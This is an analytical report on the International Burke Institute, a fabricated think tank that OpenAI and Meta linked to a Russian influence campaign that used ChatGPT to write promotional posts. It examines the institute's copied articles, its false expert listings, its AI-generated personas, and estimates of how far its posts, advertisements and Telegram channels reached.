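# The International Burke Institute influence operation: how far it reached and why it matters

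## The campaign and the two judgments of it

The International Burke Institute (IBI) is a self-described "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. OpenAI and Meta place it at the centre of a covert influence operation run from Russia. An influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI published the first detailed account of this one, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), on 25 August 2026. The company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Russian, hid their location and asked for social media posts, mostly in English, that advertised IBI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, then removed 24 accounts and pages belonging to the same campaign. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company found them after OpenAI shared information with it.

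That summer, the IBI website carried research papers, country reports and a long list of experts, among them the linguist Noam Chomsky and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. IBI's main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which ranked nearly 200 countries by their supposed real independence in seven areas, including politics, the economy, the military and something IBI called "cognitive sovereignty". IBI credited the work to more than a hundred experts from fifty countries. The United States ranked first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia, according to *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026), an investigation for the Czech outlet Investigace.cz.

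That order looks odd for Russian propaganda, and some coverage has misreported it. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* lists the United States among the countries that scored lower than Russia, but the ranking puts it at the top. The order makes more sense given Meta's description of how the operators used the index. They cited it to argue that certain countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union, and putting the United States at the top does not weaken that argument.

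Several of the listed experts did not know they were listed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose article the site offered for download, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). UNICEF, which IBI named as a partner, also denied an association with the institute.

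IBI rejects the whole account. On 26 August, the day after the French newspaper Le Monde reported OpenAI's findings, IBI answered the newspaper with a statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes at length. IBI described itself as a real institute that operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". It also argued that citations of its publications or index by third parties do not prove cooperation or funding. That reasoning is fair, since strangers can promote an institute without its knowledge. But the site's contents contradict the claim about attribution. OpenAI had shown that the site published an article by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute under the name of an Australian professor of food science, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found that after the exposure the site quietly changed the byline to one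 of the real authors.

It is less certain who controlled the institute than who promoted it. OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT accounts "very likely originated in Russia". It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were connected. Ynet cites a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel that online evidence links IBI to Dor Moriah, a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds and with alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Meta was blunter and described the creation of a "fabricated think tank" as the operation's central tactic. OpenAI also wrote that the operation had built the infrastructure, despite its caution about the people in Israel. If the operators borrowed an existing institution instead, they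 deserve less credit for the infrastructure.

### From registration to exposure

Someone registered the site's domain in February 2025, but Šlerka found only a placeholder page there in July 2025 and dates the start of intensive activity to the end of that summer. Quiroz-Gutierrez searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and saw nothing published before October. The articles OpenAI sampled are dated from September 2025 onwards. These accounts differ by a few weeks at most, and the gap may not mean much, because the archive saves a page only when its crawler visits and whoever ran the site chose the dates on the articles. By any of these accounts, IBI had been publishing for about a year or less when OpenAI exposed it.

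Šlerka obtained a document in which staff of the Social Design Agency (SDA), a sanctioned Moscow firm that runs influence campaigns for the Kremlin, proposed setting up a think tank in Israel. The document may be part of the campaign's history, since its metadata carry a date less than two months before the domain registration. However, Šlerka found no evidence that SDA ran IBI and no overlap between their technical systems.

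The table includes two later publications. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* is an analysis by Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* is a second OpenAI report, about a different Russian campaign. The date of Meta's report comes from Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

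| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2024 | Date in the metadata of SDA's plan for a think tank in Israel | Šlerka |
| 22 February 2025 | Registration of the IBI domain | Šlerka |
| Late summer to October 2025 | First articles and regular activity on the site | Šlerka, Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI's report on the campaign | OpenAI |
| 26 August 2026 | IBI's denial | The Jerusalem Post |
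| 27 August 2026 | Meta's report on the accounts it removed | Combat Antisemitism Movement |
| 3 September 2026 | CFR analysis | Brandt |
| 7 October 2026 | Investigation in Czech on Investigace.cz | Šlerka |
| 8 October 2026 | English version of that investigation on VSquare | Šlerka |
| 8 October 2026 | OpenAI's report on a separate Russian front organisation | OpenAI |

The institute's website was still publishing when Brandt wrote in September, despite the bans. OpenAI can shut ChatGPT accounts and Meta can remove pages, but neither company controls the site.

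### What OpenAI and Brandt concluded

OpenAI wrote that the operation's "immediate impact appears to have been limited". Typical posts drew few views and the official IBI accounts had few subscribers, although some of the Telegram channels had larger followings. The company saw the significance of the case "less in the audience it reached" than "in the infrastructure it had built". It reasoned that the promotional posts pointed to an institution that looked credible, with purported experts, republished academic work and its own index, and that the operators had established "assets that could be scaled over time".

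Those sentences are hedged. "Immediate" leaves room for a later or slower impact, and "could be scaled" describes a possibility. OpenAI offered no evidence that scaling had begun.

Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, reached the same mixed judgment nine days later. She called the campaign's reach "modest" and not particularly notable, but wrote that the creation of "substantial infrastructure certainly is". In her view, artificial intelligence is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations.

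The two expert assessments agree on the operation's reach, but they don't confirm each other independently, because Brandt cited no audience figures of her own and took the rating of the operation's spread from OpenAI. She did add that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current or former CFR experts, none of whom had ever heard of the institute. This gives her first-hand evidence that the list was false. It also makes CFR one of the injured parties, which could have affected her judgment of how notable the deception was.

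According to the summary at the top of Brandt's article, the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute. This also goes beyond what OpenAI reported. OpenAI wrote that the operators used ChatGPT only for isolated promotional posts and that its models did not generate the articles on the site. Meta found AI-generated photographs, videos and research articles supporting the campaign's invented people, so AI helped with more than the advertising, but Meta did not name the tools.

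OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had disrupted an operation tied to Russia that went to "such elaborate lengths". The comparison excludes Chinese, Iranian and commercial operations, so OpenAI was not calling this the most complex operation it had ever found. It also excludes Russian operations that OpenAI did not itself disrupt, and the company had been publishing such reports for only about two and a half years. A Russian campaign from 2016 could therefore have been far more elaborate without making the claim false.

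The stronger phrase, "most complex", describes a different campaign, which OpenAI reported on 8 October under the name "Dark Clark". The Singapore broadcaster CNA attributed the phrase to OpenAI the next day in the headline *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The two campaigns are easy to confuse because both involve Russian operators and a fake research body. Dark Clark used the Social Research Center, which claimed to be a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the operators recruited local people who did research for it in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. OpenAI reported Dark Clark within seven weeks of reporting IBI and rated its spread two categories higher,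 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The English-language coverage by Fortune, Ynet and The Jerusalem Post worked from the published report, and none of it quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying anything stronger about IBI. The Jerusalem Post did change the report's meaning by writing that the operation's *impact* was based more on its infrastructure than on its reach, where OpenAI had written "significance". An institution that nobody has yet consulted has had no impact, though it may well be significant as a warning or as a sign of ambition.

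### Reach, uptake, effect and infrastructure

Much of the trouble comes from the word "impact", which covers several quantities that can move independently.

*Reach* is how many people could have seen the material, measured by platform counts of views, followers or subscribers. A post on a Telegram channel with 10,000 subscribers can reach 10,000 people, even if most of them scroll past it. These counts are too high when some followers are fake, and too low when people copy the material elsewhere.

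*Uptake* is the use of the material by outsiders, as when a newspaper prints its country's rank in the Burke Sovereignty Index, a scholar cites an IBI paper, or a chatbot offers the index as a source. The operators' own follower counts don't measure uptake, so finding it requires searching news archives, bibliographies and chatbot answers. A related concept is *breakout*, the spread of material from the operators' own accounts to real communities or other media, as when an ordinary member of a Facebook group reposts an IBI article. Researchers built the Breakout Scale on this idea, and OpenAI rated IBI near the middle of it.

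*Effect* is a change in what people believe or do that the material caused. If a German reader stops supporting military aid to Ukraine after reading an IBI country report, the report had an effect only if the reader would otherwise have kept supporting it. Nobody can observe what that reader would have thought without the report, so researchers need a comparison, usually an experiment in which some people see the material and others do not. Neither OpenAI nor Brandt reported such a comparison.

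*Infrastructure* means a campaign's lasting assets. Here, these are the website, the index, the expert list, the papers, the channels and the personas, which are invented people presented online as real. For example, the index stayed online after OpenAI banned the accounts that advertised it, and anyone could still find it with a search engine. Registration records, leaked plans and an inspection of the site can show how much infrastructure the operators built and perhaps what they hoped for, but they cannot show that any reader believed the material.

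The two judgments do not conflict, because they are about different things. "Limited" and "modest" describe the campaign's reach, with a little breakout in OpenAI's case, while "notable" and "significance" describe its infrastructure.

Neither OpenAI nor Brandt examined whether newspapers or scholars had cited the institute. Šlerka, writing a month after Brandt, found the index and several IBI studies in reputable media and academic texts. Such citations could change the estimate of reach, because the citing outlets' readers may also see the institute's work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that in the campaigns it reported in October, efforts to plant false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than efforts built on fake social media accounts. View counts on the institute's own posts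 may therefore be a poor measure of success for an operation that set out to look like a source worth citing.

The verdict on infrastructure is harder to test because it is partly a forecast. A fake institute matters to public opinion only if it eventually brings its makers readers, citations or changed minds that ordinary fake accounts would not have brought at the same cost. The Burke Institute might do so for years, or its exposure in August 2026 might have permanently ruined its name.

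## What investigators found inside the operation

OpenAI began by investigating social media posts that a group of ChatGPT accounts had generated. The posts advertised the institute and led the company to its website.

In such a case, an AI company has evidence that nobody else has, because it can read what a user typed into the chatbot and what came back. If the same text later appears on X or LinkedIn, investigators can trace the post to the account that requested it and see what else its user asked for. Some of what OpenAI learned about this campaign was not visible in the public posts. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, and one of them repeatedly asked for summaries, in Russian, of what a set of Telegram channels had been doing.

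However, OpenAI can see only how its own products were used. It cannot see what the operators typed into a competitor's chatbot, who paid them, or who holds the password to the website. One of its most important findings is that its models did not generate the articles on the site, but another company's AI tool could have. OpenAI also did not say whether it searched all of its models' output for the articles or only output from the accounts it had banned. A search of the banned accounts alone would have missed articles that a colleague generated with a different account.

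A social media company such as Meta can see which accounts run a page and how the operators pay for advertisements, but it usually cannot see how they wrote the text.

### What AI made

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting articles on the IBI website. They published these posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, through both accounts with the institute's name and logo and accounts that posed as ordinary people but did little except post IBI articles. They also used ChatGPT to write replies to real Substack users on a range of topics, typically asking them to follow the IBI channel.

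Two of the operators did work that was less connected to the institute. One generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. The other made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente, that focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. Only some of these channels mentioned IBI, so the people promoting the institute seem to have also worked on other propaganda.

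One of the channels, "American Observer", posed as an American outlet and had a profile picture from ChatGPT, but its description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Any current chatbot would have corrected that phrase if asked, so the operators either did not use the chatbot for everything or did not use it well.

Meta found a more ambitious use of AI on Instagram, where the operators had invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Meta calls them "full-stack synthetic personas" because AI supplied several layers of each one. A persona had a generated profile photo, videos in which the same nonexistent face spoke to the camera, and supporting material elsewhere. Fake accounts have used generated photos for years, and a suspicious reader may know to distrust them, but video of the same face talking is harder to dismiss.

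It is less clear how much of the supporting material AI produced. Meta lists this material as "bios, research articles, and/or graphics", which does not establish that AI wrote any of the research articles. The operators placed fabricated papers on academic hosting platforms under the names of fictitious authors, but people may have written those papers.

Every influence network that Meta described in the same report used generative AI in some form, so the use of AI alone does not set this campaign apart. Meta used the IBI personas to illustrate one trend, the combination of text, images and video in a single false identity. Its example of another trend, the automation of whole workflows, was a commercial operation in Israel that had connected its fake accounts directly to an AI service to mass-produce comments. OpenAI and Meta describe no automation of that kind in what they published about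 IBI.

### Was it an "AI-built institution"?

The operators copied most of the institute's papers and took its experts' names from real people. Nobody has shown how they made its index, but OpenAI reported that the country reports based on it did not come from its models either. The summary above Brandt's article credits ChatGPT with an institute "complete with papers, an index, and real experts", which OpenAI's evidence does not support for any of the three. The body of the article, which describes AI as a tool for promoting the infrastructure, is more accurate.

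A person probably wrote the first draft of some of the site's own articles. An IBI article on Germany refers to the "Svetofor coalition", meaning the former government of socialists, liberals and greens that Germans call the traffic-light coalition. "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and, according to OpenAI, in some other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would hardly use the word, so OpenAI concluded that someone had drafted the text in a Slavic language and run it through machine translation. Machine translation is AI in a broad sense, but it was common long before ChatGPT, and a modern chatbot would be unlikely to leave the word untranslated.

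One piece of evidence on the other side comes from *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) by CRC, a research group that studies hostile influence campaigns. It describes how hackers calling themselves Rotten Reliable News took over the IBI site in October and turned it into a satirical underwear catalogue. The hackers called it a "dirty vibe coded site". Vibe coding means letting an AI write software from plain-language requests, often without checking the result. They said a basic flaw had let them turn an ordinary user account into an administrator's. If they are right, AI literally built the institute's website. However, they wanted to ridicule the institute, human programmers also leave such flaws, and CRC reported the remark without confirming it.

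Most of the institute's scholarship was copied, which has cost almost nothing since the 1990s, so the case doesn't show that every improvement in chatbots will make the next fake institute cheaper and better. ChatGPT gave the operators fluent posts in English and German, but without the copied articles their think tank would have had very little research to show. The published evidence best fits an institution that people assembled largely by copying and then advertised with AI, using AI-generated faces to make it look credible.

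### The 36 articles

OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts and dated between September 2025 and May 2026. It found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet, and some were years old.

In one case, IBI took a study of the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a programme of Chinese-financed infrastructure in Pakistan, and credited it to a University of Nottingham professor who works on South Asian politics. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, had written the study, and Cambridge University Press had published it in July 2025. The Nottingham professor was a plausible author, so a casual reader would have had no reason to check.

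The Migration Policy Institute article has a much less plausible byline. IBI named its author as Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, and used a photo of her identical to one on a 2017 conference page. OpenAI interpreted such misattributions as an attempt to look legitimate while obscuring where the content came from, but this one may have been a mistake. One of the article's three real authors is Kate Hooper, who works at the Migration Policy Institute, and IBI's page presented Howell as an expert there. The person or program that built the page may have confused the two names and then fetched the wrong photograph.

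At least 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI examined were copies. The other two may be copies as well, since failing to find an original does not prove that anyone wrote them for IBI. If OpenAI had drawn the 36 at random, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the copied share of all such articles between about 82% and 98%. OpenAI did not say how it chose them, so the interval is only a guide, but there would still be a great deal of copying even if the selection was fairly lopsided.

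The sample covers only the articles attached to experts, so it does not show how much of the text in the country reports or index pages was copied. OpenAI counted copied articles and said that some had false bylines, but did not say how many. At least one article, by Susan Ariel Aaronson, appeared on the site under her own name. The sample therefore does not support Quiroz-Gutierrez's report in Fortune that 34 articles carried the wrong name.

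The check refutes the impression that a large group of scholars was writing for the institute. IBI could answer that it calls part of its site an open-access library, and that libraries hold other people's writing. But if the site had presented the articles as a reading list, with the right names and sources, the copying would be little more than a copyright issue.

The operators' own views appeared in the country reports. OpenAI found that these often veered into polemic, and that many of the single-country reports were about critics of Russia's war in Ukraine. The report on France, for example, described the country under President Macron as "opened like a safe" and sold off in parts. A visitor who found such a report next to a paper from Cambridge University Press might trust it more than if it had appeared on a Telegram channel.

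### Borrowed names

IBI's list of experts ran to hundreds of names, according to Šlerka. Reporters and researchers have checked only a few of them, with these results:

| Name on the IBI site | What the check found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Susan Ariel Aaronson, George Washington University | Denied any association | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno | Learned of the listing from a reporter | Šlerka |
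| At least three current or former CFR experts | Had never heard of IBI | Brandt |
| Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping | Died before IBI existed | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky | Had not commented publicly | Šlerka |
| UNICEF, as a partner institution | Denied being a partner | Brandt |

The dead scholars are the clearest cases of false membership. Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, and Jiang, a Chinese jurist, died before the institute existed, so neither can have agreed to join. Polčák told Šlerka that he had "no idea what this is about". Fukuyama and Chomsky, the most famous names, are the least certain cases, because the only evidence against their membership is that so many other listings turned out to be false.

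These checks were not a random sample either. Reporters tend to call prominent people or people in their own country, and CFR noticed its own staff. A few people on the list may have known about it and agreed, but none of those who answered these inquiries confirmed a connection.

The false listings also weaken IBI's defence about third parties, because outsiders cannot add names to its website. Brandt noticed that IBI's public statement did not address UNICEF's denial and that the website still listed UNICEF as a partner afterwards.

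### What the index measured

On its methodology page, IBI lists the indicators and data sources behind the Burke Sovereignty Index and says the index combines statistics with expert ratings. Šlerka found that the page does not give the experts' answers or explain in detail how IBI turns the data into scores. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate a country's result. If a country scores badly on "cognitive sovereignty", they cannot tell how much of the score comes from a published statistic and how much from an unnamed expert's opinion, or whether there was an expert at all.

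OpenAI wrote that the operation used the index "to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries", and Brandt described it in similar terms. That description is hard to reconcile with the index ranking the United States first. OpenAI's own report quotes an IBI text in which President Trump arrives in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world.

The order of the countries resolves part of the tension. Only China and Switzerland rank between the United States and Russia, so Russia is above every member of the European Union, a flattering position for a country under heavy sanctions.

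In IBI's essay about Beijing, Trump leaves China after steps that the institute calls a "voluntary reduction in autonomy", so the top score mainly makes the loss look larger. OpenAI's description fits essays like this one better than it fits the ranking.

Šlerka remarks that the index does not look like propaganda at first glance. That may also have made it more useful to the operators than a cruder table, because an editor who would reject a ranking with Russia in first place might print one with Russia in fourth. There is no evidence that the makers reasoned this way. Without the scoring rules, it is impossible to tell whether they chose the order or entered real statistics and accepted the result.

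### Russia and Israel

Several clues point to a Russian origin, some more strongly than others. The operators wrote prompts in Russian, but millions of people outside Russia speak the language. They also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Anyone in Russia would need one because OpenAI does not allow access from there, but many people elsewhere use them too. The instruction to hide signs of a Russian author is stronger evidence, because an émigré with a legitimate marketing job would have little reason to give it. The requests for summaries in Russian suggest that someone who preferred to read Russian wanted to know how the channels were doing. OpenAI may have unpublished technical evidence, and its phrase "very likely" leaves some room for error.

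Meta also found links to people in Russia. Meta started from OpenAI's information, so its conclusion is not fully independent, but Meta examined different accounts with different records. It published technical indicators that other researchers can check, while OpenAI's report on the campaign does not include any.

Neither company said who employed the operators. Meta attributed the network behind IBI only to "actors in Russia". This looks deliberate, because the same report attributes other campaigns to specific Russian organisations, including the Social Design Agency. The published evidence therefore supports a Russian origin more firmly than it supports an order from the Russian state.

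In its denial, IBI also said it had chosen Tel Aviv deliberately. The Jerusalem Post quotes its explanation that Israel is "a natural setting for independent thought". In September, Brandt found no founder or leader named on the website and no name under the denial. By the end of October, the institute had appointed a director. According to CRC, the director called the hack a crime under Israeli law and said IBI had reported it to the authorities. The site and its Telegram channel were publishing again by 2 November.

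OpenAI left open what connection the handful of real people in Israel had to the operators. VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026), a joint investigation with Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim, partly answers that question by linking the institute to a suspected Russian spy. According to *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, ipress.ua's Ukrainian translation of the investigation, the suspicion comes from Estonian authorities, the institute's founders in Israel have close ties to the man, and one founder promoted IBI's interests among members of the Israeli parliament.

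These findings make it harder to picture IBI as just a website invented by someone in Russia. They fit better with an organisation that has real founders in Israel, false claims about its scholars, and promoters in Russia who hid their location. But a suspect may be innocent, and knowing one does not prove that the founders took instructions from him. It is still unclear who was in charge. The people in Israel may have hired the promoters, the promoters' superiors may have put the people in Israel in place, or both may have worked for somebody else.

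### The case for regular reports

Drawing on the case, Brandt argues that AI companies should routinely publish what they find out about influence operations, as social media companies have come to do over the past decade. AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. In her view, consistent reports would create a public record of foreign influence campaigns, give journalists and academics leads to follow, and enable other companies to act.

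What happened after OpenAI's report supports her point about leads. OpenAI had looked mainly at ChatGPT accounts and a sample of articles. Within two months, reporters had found the dead scholars and the unwitting vice-rector in Brno and traced founders in Israel, little of which OpenAI could have learned from prompts.

Regular reports would have weaknesses that Brandt does not discuss. A company chooses which cases to publish, so its reports cannot show how common such campaigns are. Outsiders cannot inspect the prompts, so they have to trust the company even where it has an interest in the answer, such as whether its models wrote the propaganda. Operators can also avoid scrutiny by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers, so that no company has their prompts.

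Her point about other companies has the most direct support. Meta maintains that its usual methods, which look for suspicious behaviour and technical traces, still work against operations that use AI. But it found the small IBI network of 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts only after reviewing information from OpenAI. Those accounts included the talking analysts, which OpenAI's report does not mention. Meta published only two days after OpenAI, so OpenAI probably shared the tip privately before releasing its report. The case is therefore better evidence for cooperation between companies than for publication.

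## How many people the posts and accounts reached

The operators used at least eight platforms, and audience numbers are public for only three of them. Meta counted about 200 accounts following at least one of the network's Facebook Pages and about 200 following at least one of its Instagram accounts. OpenAI said the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It described the other view and subscriber counts only as low and gave no figures for X, LinkedIn or Substack. Meta also found the campaign on TikTok and YouTube but gave no audience figures for either.

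"Low" could mean 20 views or 2,000. OpenAI has been more exact in other cases. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, reported that the main X account of a Russian operation aimed at Africa had 172 followers.

### Views

A view count is the number of times a platform displayed a post. It measures reach better than a follower count does, because it includes non-followers who saw the post and excludes followers who didn't. But one person who sees a post twice may count as two views, and someone who scrolls past in half a second can count the same as someone who reads it carefully.

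Other Russian operations have drawn far more views. InCyber's *NewsGuard details a Russian disinformation campaign by Storm-1516 targeting France* gives figures for five fabricated stories that circulated between December 2024 and March 2025. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found 38,877 posts sharing them, with 55.8 million views in total. That averages about 1,400 views per post, so the high total is largely due to the number of posts. The figures for the two operations aren't directly comparable, because NewsGuard's count covers the spread of the stories across social media, while OpenAI was describing the Burke Institute operation's own posts.

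A single post can also get many views if the account already has an audience. United24 Media's *Russia runs ChatGPT-powered propaganda farms to target Africa* describes a post that received 150,000 views on X. ChatGPT had generated it for Rybar, a popular Russian military blog. IBI's promoters also used ChatGPT but got few views, so the quality of the writing probably didn't limit their reach.

OpenAI's statement about typical posts does not rule out an exceptional one. If 99 posts get 50 views each and one gets 100,000, the typical post has 50 views, but the campaign has about 105,000. OpenAI would probably have mentioned such a post, though, because it would have been important evidence against OpenAI's conclusion.

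### Followers on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's numbers are the most reliable available, because Meta can see who follows what. It counted each account once per platform, even if the account followed several of the Pages. It did not say how many people followed the campaign on both platforms, so the total is between about 200 and 400. Meta appears to round its follower counts to the nearest hundred, so "about 200" could mean anything from 150 to 249.

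The follower counts cover the 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts that Meta removed. They do not include friends or followers of the 7 personal Facebook accounts, or people who saw a post without following a Page or account. Some of the followers may be the operators' own accounts.

Even with generous allowances, the audience was tiny. Meta gave follower counts for twelve networks in the same report, and IBI's had the fewest. The next smallest, a pro-Ukrainian network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, had about 500 Instagram followers, and a network linked to the Social Design Agency had about 1,300 Page followers. The largest, a commercial operation in Israel, had about 280,500 followers across Facebook and Instagram.

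Meta estimated that an Iranian network that posed as American activists and students had "moderate" reach, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. About 79,400 accounts followed that network on Instagram, roughly 200 times IBI's total on both platforms. Meta did not publish a rating of IBI's reach. Axios adds that state-backed campaigns typically have low reach.

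Like IBI, a network run from Belarus and aimed at Poland had very few Page followers (about 200), but it had about 3,300 more on Instagram, according to Reform.news' *Meta Exposes Influence Network Operating From Belarus Against Poland*.

### What the advertising bought

IBI's operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, paid for mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta's report gives follower counts and advertising spending for five networks, so their spending per follower can be compared. The table adds Facebook and Instagram followers together, so anyone who followed a network on both is counted twice.

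| Network in Meta's report | Followers | Advertising | Spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBI, from Russia, aimed mainly at France | 400 | $6,400 | $16.00 |
| From Russia, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | $27,600 | $0.43 |
| From France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | 189,600 | $21,400 | $0.11 |
| From Russia, aimed at Hungary | 15,200 | $1,400 | $0.09 |
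| Commercial operation from Israel, aimed at several countries | 280,500 | $100 | $0.0004 |

IBI spent about 37 to 170 times as much per follower as the other three networks with substantial advertising. If the same 200 people followed it on both platforms, its spending per follower rises to $32.

The followers of the other networks may include fake or bought accounts, but this can't explain such a large gap. Even if 95% of the followers of each of those three networks were fake and all of IBI's were real, the most expensive of the three would have spent about $8.50 per real follower, about half of IBI's figure.

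A better explanation is that the networks' advertisements had different purposes. The operators in France and Spain ran patriotic advertisements without obvious political content to gain followers, and later showed those followers political posts. Meta did not say what IBI's advertisements were for. If they sent people to the institute's website, a reader could click through and read the Burke Sovereignty Index without ever following a Page.

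The other figures also have problems. Some of the Pages in the Hungarian case had posted real news for months before the operators renamed them, so some followers may have arrived before the advertisements. The Israeli operation's figure is so low because it spread its posts through automated comments and hardly advertised. The table does not include the cost of the software, the fake accounts and the staff.

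The ratio therefore shows that IBI gained very few followers on Meta's platforms for the money it spent on advertising, though the advertisements may still have reached many people.

The advertisements may have reached many people. Facebook generally charges advertisers when it displays an advertisement or when someone clicks on it, so the $6,400 in spending suggests that Meta showed these advertisements to users. By contrast, Meta typically blocks advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. Meta did not publish the number of times it displayed IBI's advertisements or the price. At an assumed $5 to $15 per thousand displays, $6,400 would have bought about 430,000 to 1.3 million displays. If each viewer saw three on average, the advertisements would have reached about 140,000 to 430,000 people.

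That estimate depends on guesses about price and repetition, so the true number could lie outside the range. But even the low end is hundreds of times the number of followers. OpenAI did not mention the advertising when it assessed the campaign's impact. Brandt, who wrote a week after Meta published the figure, did not discuss it either. Both judged that few people saw the campaign, which fits what is known about its ordinary posts, but nobody has tested that judgment against the paid ones.

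Still, an advertisement in a news feed is a shallow form of contact. If hundreds of thousands of people did see IBI's advertisements, almost none were interested enough to follow a Page.

### The Telegram channels

One Telegram channel has 10,000 followers, 25 times as many as all the campaign's Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts combined. Telegram is therefore the largest measured audience in the case, but its size is also the easiest to misinterpret.

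The twelve channels that got their logos from one of the operators would have between 120,000 and 240,000 subscriptions altogether if OpenAI's range applied to all of them. Some may have had fewer or more followers, since OpenAI wrote that the channels "generally" had that many. It did not publish a count for each channel.

Adding up the channels' subscribers also counts some people more than once. The twelve channels focused on five countries, and few people probably subscribed to both a German and a Turkish channel. The overlap could be much larger among channels for the same country, because someone who enjoys one anti-government German channel is likely to subscribe to another.

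Most of this audience may never have heard of the institute, since only some of the channels posted about it. If four of the twelve channels mentioned the institute, each had 15,000 subscribers, and a third of those subscribers saw the posts, the posts would have had about 20,000 viewers, and fewer after removing duplicates and bots. These inputs are guesses, but they show how far the institute's audience could fall below the headline total.

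These inputs are invented for illustration, since OpenAI did not publish the real ones.

Nobody has published a check for bots among the subscribers either. Bots are common in pro-Russian activity on Telegram. In July 2025, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, analysed 3,634 bots that were spreading propaganda in channels popular in occupied parts of Ukraine. Those bots posted messages and did not necessarily inflate subscriber numbers, so the finding is a reason to check IBI's channels but does not show that their subscribers are fake.

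Outsiders can't see a channel's list of subscribers, but they can spot channels where many subscribers are probably fake or inactive, such as one with 15,000 subscribers whose posts get 200 views each, or one that gained 5,000 subscribers overnight. Telegram shows a view count on each channel post, so a researcher with the list of channels could add up the views of every post that mentioned IBI. Operators can buy fake views too, but this total would still be a much better estimate of reach than the subscriber range.

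Subscriber counts can also understate reach, because they leave out people who read copies of the posts on other sites. Maldita.es' *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025) examined 25 Telegram channels that fed the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque sites of Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian material. Pravda republished nearly a third of the channels' posts, usually within five to ten minutes. Maldita.es chose the channels that Pravda referenced most, so the share for an ordinary channel would be lower. There is no published evidence that Pravda copied the channels in the IBI case.

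### The records that would settle it

Meta could resolve the largest uncertainty by publishing how many people saw IBI's advertisements, in which countries, and how many clicked. Some of this should already be public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep an archive of advertisements for a year after they last ran, including how many people each one reached in the EU. But when a platform removes an advertisement for breaking its rules, the archive leaves out the content and the advertiser's name, so outsiders may be unable to tell which entries were IBI's.

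X, LinkedIn, Substack, TikTok and YouTube have view counts for the posts on their platforms. OpenAI must have looked at some of these counts to conclude that views were low, and it could publish the median and highest counts and the number of posts without revealing anything about its methods.

The operation existed to promote a website, so the most useful records are that website's server logs. They show how many visits the site received and which pages people opened, and they often include referral data, the address of the page that sent the visitor. Referral data could show whether readers of the index came from an advertisement, a search engine or a newspaper's link, although visits from phone apps often lack them. Whoever runs the site controls the logs, and its hosting company may hold some of them.

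Nobody appears to have published a traffic estimate for ibi.institute. Companies such as Similarweb estimate website visits without the site's own visitor records, so their figures are uncertain even for an established think tank. Similarweb (2026) labels its figures for the Tony Blair Institute as estimates and invites the site's owner to verify them by connecting Google Analytics, which records actual visits. It estimates that the average visit lasts 43 seconds, so a visit to a think tank's site often involves little reading.

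Any estimate for IBI would also need to cover the right period, because visits after 25 August 2026 include journalists, researchers and people who had just read that the institute was fake. The hackers replaced the site with their parody in October, within hours of an investigation by the Russian exile outlet The Insider, according to the outlet's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026). A rise in traffic that month could come entirely from people visiting the parody.

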